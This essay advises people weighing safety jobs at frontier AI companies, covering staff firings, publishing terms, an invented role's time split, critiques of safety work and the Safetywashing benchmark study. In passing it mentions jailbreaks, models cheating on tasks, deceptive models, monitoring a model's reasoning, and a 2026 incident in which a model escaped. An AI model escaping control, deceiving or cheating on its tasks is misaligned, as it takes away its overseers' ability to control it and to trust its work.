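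Current staff face other limits. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. They also warned that the firings might have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but an applicant can ask what staff may share with regulators, auditors and outside researchers, and who approves it. The law may not help much because, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and many of the AI risks that worry staff involve nothing illegal.

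Joe Carlsmith, who has written about AI risk for years, settled the terms for his public writing before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his own work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He still expects informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time to limit what he writes, and says that being unable to do the public writing he wants would be a strong reason to leave.

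Carlsmith announced the agreement in an essay arguing that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment. That suggests Anthropic tolerates some criticism, but he published the essay before his first day, so it is a weak test of the agreement. A recruit without his reputation may get less generous terms, but can still ask for an equally clear rule and for an example of criticism that a current employee has published.

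### An invented role

Suppose a company offers someone a job as a "safety research engineer". The manager says they would spend 50% of their time on misuse filters for product launches, 30% on general post-training and 20% on alignment research. This mix is plausible, and the job's value to someone worried about catastrophic risk depends mostly on what the filters block.

If the filters block help with biological weapons and major cyberattacks, 70% of the job is aimed at catastrophic risk. If they block spam, fraud and sexual images, the figure is 20%, or one day a week, which is less than the time spent making the model generally better. If the filter work is split evenly between the two groups of harms, the figure is 45%. If the filters target child exploitation, someone who wants to protect children could find half the job worthwhile and the alignment research irrelevant.

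These percentages measure time, and an hour of one kind of work may matter far more than an hour of another. A filter for biological weapons reduces risk less if the company already has a good one, or if managers switch it off when it annoys customers. The time spent on post-training could reduce risk more if the work involves catching models that cheat on their tasks, but not if it aims only at higher coding scores.

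The share of time for alignment research is also the easiest to lose. If launch work takes up all of the employee's time in two quarters of the year, a 20% share averages out to 10%. The applicant should ask how much alignment research the last person in the job finished. The job deserves serious consideration if the share is 70% and there is evidence that launches wait for the filters. If the share is 20%, an applicant focused on catastrophic risk should probably turn the job down unless it offers a definite route to a better one.

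### After joining

A new employee can check the manager's description by recording each week roughly how much time they spent on each kind of work, using the same categories as in the interview and leaving out anything confidential. After three months, the notes will show whether 20% of their time goes to alignment research.

It helps to plan reviews before starting the job, perhaps at three months, six months and a year, and after any major launch. Pay at these companies often rewards staying, at least in the first few years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should as a result. There is usually another batch of equity to wait for, so setting dates in advance is safer than planning to reconsider at a good moment.

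A safety job may drift towards product work through a series of reasonable requests. A launch delays a research project, then the next launch does the same, and the manager begins to judge the team by product measures. One critic of OpenAI, writing during the dispute over the job board, thought employers could gradually replace the question "How much does this project help safety?" with "Is anyone sure it will never help?" Someone should take it as a warning if they notice themselves defending their work the second way, or if their share of product work has grown at two reviews in a row.

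The employee's judgement can drift too. The same critic described a friend who, after careful thought, had concluded that working at OpenAI was good alignment research. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. This is one second-hand story, but Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that holding a very different view from the people around him took active effort. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company and staying in close touch with people who work on catastrophic risk. These people can look at the record of time and ask awkward questions. A change of mind isn't always drift, though, because colleagues may sometimes have good arguments.

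After a bad review, the employee can ask for the original split of work back or look for a better team before resigning. 80,000 Hours advises choosing a few important issues to raise and otherwise doing the job well, because managers listen more to strong performers.

The conditions for leaving should be definite enough that a friend could tell whether they had been met. Someone who took the invented job for its biological weapons filters might decide to leave if, at two reviews in a row, they were spending less than half their time on those filters and alignment research combined. They might also leave if the company released a model without safeguards that its own policy requires, or refused to let staff publish an important safety finding. Turner left over a similarly definite event, Google's signing of the Pentagon deal.

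Employees also need to be able to afford to leave. Carlsmith plans to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its equity lose value. A new employee can do the same by living on less than their salary and leaving unsold equity out of the household budget. Equity they still hold after leaving may also count against them when they apply to employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators, so they should ask before joining when and how they could sell it.

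## The disagreement over which work reduces risk

Two applicants could ask the same manager the same questions, get honest answers and still disagree about whether to take the job. One might believe that all safety research at a frontier AI company does harm, while the other expects good safety research to improve the product. Informed people hold both views, and they differ mainly on how dangerous it is to speed up AI and how much control one employee has over what the company does with their work.

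### The competing standards

In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) rejects technical safety jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He thinks the researchers there can't catch up, because they look for general ways to contain a model while other engineers keep making it more complex and connecting it to more of the outside world. He also thinks their findings help the company. A method for inspecting a model also helps engineers turn it into products, and a report about a dangerous capability may give a colleague the idea of building it. Ellen would welcome staff who narrowed the range of uses for these systems, as engineers do with other machines, but he doubts that leaders who want AI everywhere would allow it.

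If he is right about containment, even a sincere and well-funded safety team is wasting its time. But his case depends heavily on that premise, which matters much less for some jobs than for others. For example, someone who stops thieves from copying model weights isn't trying to contain the model's behaviour, and doesn't make the model more useful either.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, would allow more. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he accepts real safety work that "will not effectively end up as capabilities work", provided the applicant has checked this personally. He rejects building more capable models to gain influence or experience. He says that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, directly push frontier AI forward, and that anyone who fears extinction could do almost anything else. He calls himself a moderate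 because he knows reasonable people who think nobody should work for these companies.

An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours thought one person's contribution to capabilities was too small to worry about. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add about 1/6,000. That seems to be the wrong group to count for a frontier job. One more person among 1,000 at the frontier adds six times as much, and frontier companies try to hire people who will contribute more than average.

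Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, thinks it makes no sense to criticise safety work for making models better. He told 80,000 Hours that the goal of safety is a model that does what people want, which customers want too. Invented facts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, already make AI less useful commercially. He would sooner criticise a technique with no path to being useful, except for work such as evaluations, which reduce risk in another way. He judges work by whether it produces differential safety progress, meaning it improves safety more than general capabilities. He adds that work that advanced both a lot might be excellent.

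People who think time is short would dispute that last point. One of the 11 experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, an older survey, imagined an alignment problem that takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study, or ten years with it. If humanity had only five years after such AI arrived, researchers could do half the work in that time, so they would need ten years beforehand for the other half. If a new safety technique made the AI arrive in eight years instead of ten, they would run out of time with a tenth of the problem unsolved, unless the technique itself solved that tenth. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a real advance in safety could leave people worse off.

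80,000 Hours and Carlsmith weigh the effects of one person's work, even at a company that may do harm overall. 80,000 Hours usually advises against work that mainly speeds up AI, but thinks a role's benefits can sometimes outweigh the harm. Carlsmith believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't think the company's overall effect settles whether he should work there. As a first guess, he expects any employee to strengthen whatever their company is already doing. But he knows safety researchers at organisations he considers worse than Anthropic, and thinks they are right to be there.

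This standard suits the variety of jobs best, but it is also the easiest to misuse, because anyone who wants a job can usually think of some good it might do. Greg Colbourn commented that Carlsmith's essay read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Carlsmith does include one useful safeguard, which is that he is wary of any case for joining that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost.

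All these standards are about catastrophic risk, but some people think safety work should focus mainly on the harm AI already does. Ellen largely agrees. "There are already increasing harms," he wrote in the discussion under his post, listing the mass collection of personal and copyrighted data, the exploitation of gig workers, untested AI in hospitals and schools, deepfakes and pollution. He urged even people who focus on long-term risks to expose such harms, because lawsuits and investigations could restrict the companies long before their systems can run without people.

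Someone could accept the first part of this without sharing Ellen's fears about the future. The victims already exist, and an investigator can find out whether a remedy helped them, which is rarely possible for work meant to prevent extinction. Another commenter in the same discussion objected that making a model less racist does only a little to prevent extinction. That is probably true, but it isn't a criticism of someone who aims to reduce racism.

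### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good test of these standards because it made models easier to control and to sell. Ellen could cite it as a clear case of alignment research that helped companies build products. Mowshowitz's standard would probably exclude it in hindsight, but a researcher applying that standard early on would have had to predict how companies would use the technique.

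The method might do well under Nanda's standard. One expert in 80,000 Hours' survey argued that aligning a language model makes it more useful without much improving the underlying model's understanding of the world, and that people generally see such understanding as a key driver of misalignment risk. But 80,000 Hours points out that better products attract investment, which companies can spend on faster progress. The method's direct effect may therefore have been good for safety and its indirect effect bad, and it is hard to say which was larger.

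People can agree on the effects of safety work and still disagree about whether they are good. One commenter in the job board dispute thought that work on human feedback had probably brought forward the release of ChatGPT, and that this was bad because it left less time for research, but was glad that the world had started to respond to AI. Another pointed out that if technical research is hopelessly far behind, earlier public attention may be worth the lost years. Someone who cares most about present-day harm would ask different questions, such as whether the method reduced abusive answers and how companies treated the workers who supplied the feedback.

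The example is a reason not to judge a job by the researchers' intentions, because people could develop this method purely to make AI safer and still speed up the whole industry.

### The 2024 benchmark study

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace this kind of argument with measurement. They asked whether the models that do well on standard safety tests, called benchmarks, are simply the more capable ones.

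They first gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, called the first principal component. A model's capabilities score was the sum of its rescaled results, each multiplied by that test's weight. This score captured 70.8% of the variation in results between the models. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark.

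| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; researchers use it to study the supervision of stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
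| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capabilities, so a company could train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Those benchmarks included the tests of human preference, which is what human feedback trains for. The three main bias benchmarks had low correlations with general capabilities, so on this measure, research on bias, a present-day harm, was easier to distinguish from capabilities work than much of what people call alignment.

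Classifying jobs this way would be a mistake, because the study compared different models, whereas a safety researcher usually tries to improve a particular one. The two comparisons can give opposite impressions. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which people use to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Lower scores are better. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Confidence matches accuracy exactly in both, and the first scores better only because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Yet a researcher who used it to compare ways of correcting overconfidence in one model could be doing real safety work.

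Researchers can also use a benchmark to test a method without trying to raise models' scores on it. For example, someone studying how a weak supervisor can catch a stronger model's errors may need hard science questions. Ren and colleagues doubt that this restraint lasts, because researchers have tended to start trying to raise scores as a benchmark becomes popular. They also say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Their study left out areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency, and many security and policy jobs have no benchmark score to improve. The study also used models from the time of Llama 3, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change.

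If a team measures its success with a benchmark, an applicant can still draw on the study and ask whether the score would have risen anyway when the company trained a bigger model.

### Whether the company would do the work anyway

In his interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin raised the objection that if safety work improves the product, the company has good reason to pay for it no matter who applies. A new employee would then have little counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what happens if they don't.

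Nanda told 80,000 Hours that companies miss many useful improvements because they generally have nobody whose whole job is to look for them. Machine learning staff also tend to concentrate on today's problems because future ones are hard to predict. When a safety problem becomes urgent, they usually add training examples that correct it. Nanda expects this to fail for deception and wants other methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, to be ready before companies need them.

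This account fits what OpenAI did in 2026, when it tightened its controls after a model escaped. But Nanda's reply is strongest for problems that don't yet hurt the company much. Customers already complain when models invent facts, so a company would probably find someone to reduce these errors even if a particular applicant didn't take the job.

Some people use the same argument to excuse harmful jobs, saying that somebody else would do the work. 80,000 Hours finds this weak. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that good candidates are scarce. A commenter on Ellen's post defended safety jobs on similar grounds, arguing that the next candidate would be less skilled and care less about safety. Ellen answered that he would rather see less talented people join. He thought that if 80,000 Hours and similar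 organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would realise that the companies needed restricting. Both could be right, because the commenter was comparing two candidates for one job, while Ellen was comparing two policies for thousands of readers.

If a safety researcher leaves and the project stops, the company probably wouldn't have done the work without them. It would also help to know whether rivals without a similar team adopted the same technique at about the same time, and whether safety staff proposed a safeguard long before an incident made it urgent. An applicant can ask what will happen to the work if the job stays empty. If the product team would do it, the applicant has a reason to look elsewhere.

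### Whether safety staff lend undeserved legitimacy

Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps these companies "recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians, and market to consumers". If so, a safety researcher could do harm just by being on the staff, no matter how good their research is.

A commenter in another discussion doubted that research on extinction was much use as publicity, because most people find the subject strange and a company can earn goodwill more cheaply with other safety work. Someone replied that the subject matters a great deal to some of the talented engineers these companies want to hire. The reply seems right about recruitment, though the commenter's doubt is more plausible when the publicity is aimed at ordinary customers.

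Carlsmith accepts that his joining Anthropic may lead some people to trust it too much. He tried to limit this by saying how far his endorsement went. He feels better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, but he is substantially more worried about misalignment than he believes its typical leader or employee is. He also might have pushed harder for regulation than it has, and he objects to any private company having the power to endanger everyone.

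That is a good answer for someone with many readers. A junior engineer can't do the same, but also lends the company much less credibility. A large team of little-known researchers is a harder case, because the company can advertise the team while the public never hears its members' private doubts.

To gauge how much this matters, someone could ask capabilities researchers whether the safety team influenced their decision to join, or check whether the company cites its safety work when it lobbies against a law. It also matters whether staff can make their support conditional. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities obtained "meaningful clarifications and commitments". This is mildly encouraging, although clarifications are easy for a company to give.

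### Whether a typical hire can keep the work on safety

Some critics think an exceptional person could reduce risk at OpenAI but that a typical recruit would not. One argued during the job board dispute that reducing risk there takes political skill, resistance to social pressure and an unusually detailed understanding of the risks, and that people can get hired without any of these. Another commenter thought a role that OpenAI called "safety" was probably genuine but still expected it to do harm. The commenter gave rough odds of 55% that the role had much to do with existential safety, and perhaps 25% that it did more good than harm on that score.

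A defender replied that people who joined OpenAI for research on catastrophic misalignment had basically not ended up doing other work against their will. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google managers were making DeepMind safety researchers spend some of their time on launching Gemini, but he said he couldn't confirm it. Neither account is strong evidence about how often companies reassign safety staff.

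Employees may come to agree with the company, in which case it doesn't need to reassign them. Mowshowitz thinks people who spend three years at such places very often leave as different people. One expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours had noticed that staff at companies doing capabilities work tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and conformity. Optimists may also be more likely to apply, and some people may have learned something that justified their optimism.

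80,000 Hours responds by recommending these jobs selectively, to people who understand the risks very well, question the effects of their own work and are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. This is sensible, but most people don't know how well they would resist the influence of a large salary and friendly colleagues, because they have never had to.

Better evidence would come from asking people with job offers what they believe and plan to work on, then following up two years later to compare those who joined with those who declined. An applicant can do a rough version of this by looking up what the people a team hired two or three years ago work on now. The risk of drifting into capabilities work also varies by job. It is low for a security engineer who guards model weights, but a researcher who trains reward models could drift into it without changing jobs.

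### The invented role by each standard

Ellen would tell the applicant to turn down the hypothetical safety research engineer job. He would give the same advice if more of the work were alignment research, because he thinks such research helps the company sell its products and look responsible.

Mowshowitz would probably object to the general post-training. The applicant might satisfy him by getting the company to remove it from the role, checking that the remaining work was real safety work, and being ready to leave if the company added it back.

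By Nanda's standard, the applicant should look at what each part of the job adds. A filter the product team would have built anyway adds little, whereas research on catching deceptive models could add a lot. The post-training would count in the job's favour only if it mainly made the model do what people want, rather than making it more capable in general.

Someone who puts present-day harm first would probably take the job if the filters protect people from fraud or child exploitation.

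80,000 Hours and Carlsmith would compare the whole job with the applicant's other options. The job could pass if the filters block extreme misuse, the company wouldn't have built equally good ones without the applicant, and the applicant copes well with pressure. If the applicant also had an offer to test dangerous capabilities at an independent organisation such as METR, they should probably take that offer, because it doesn't involve the post-training.
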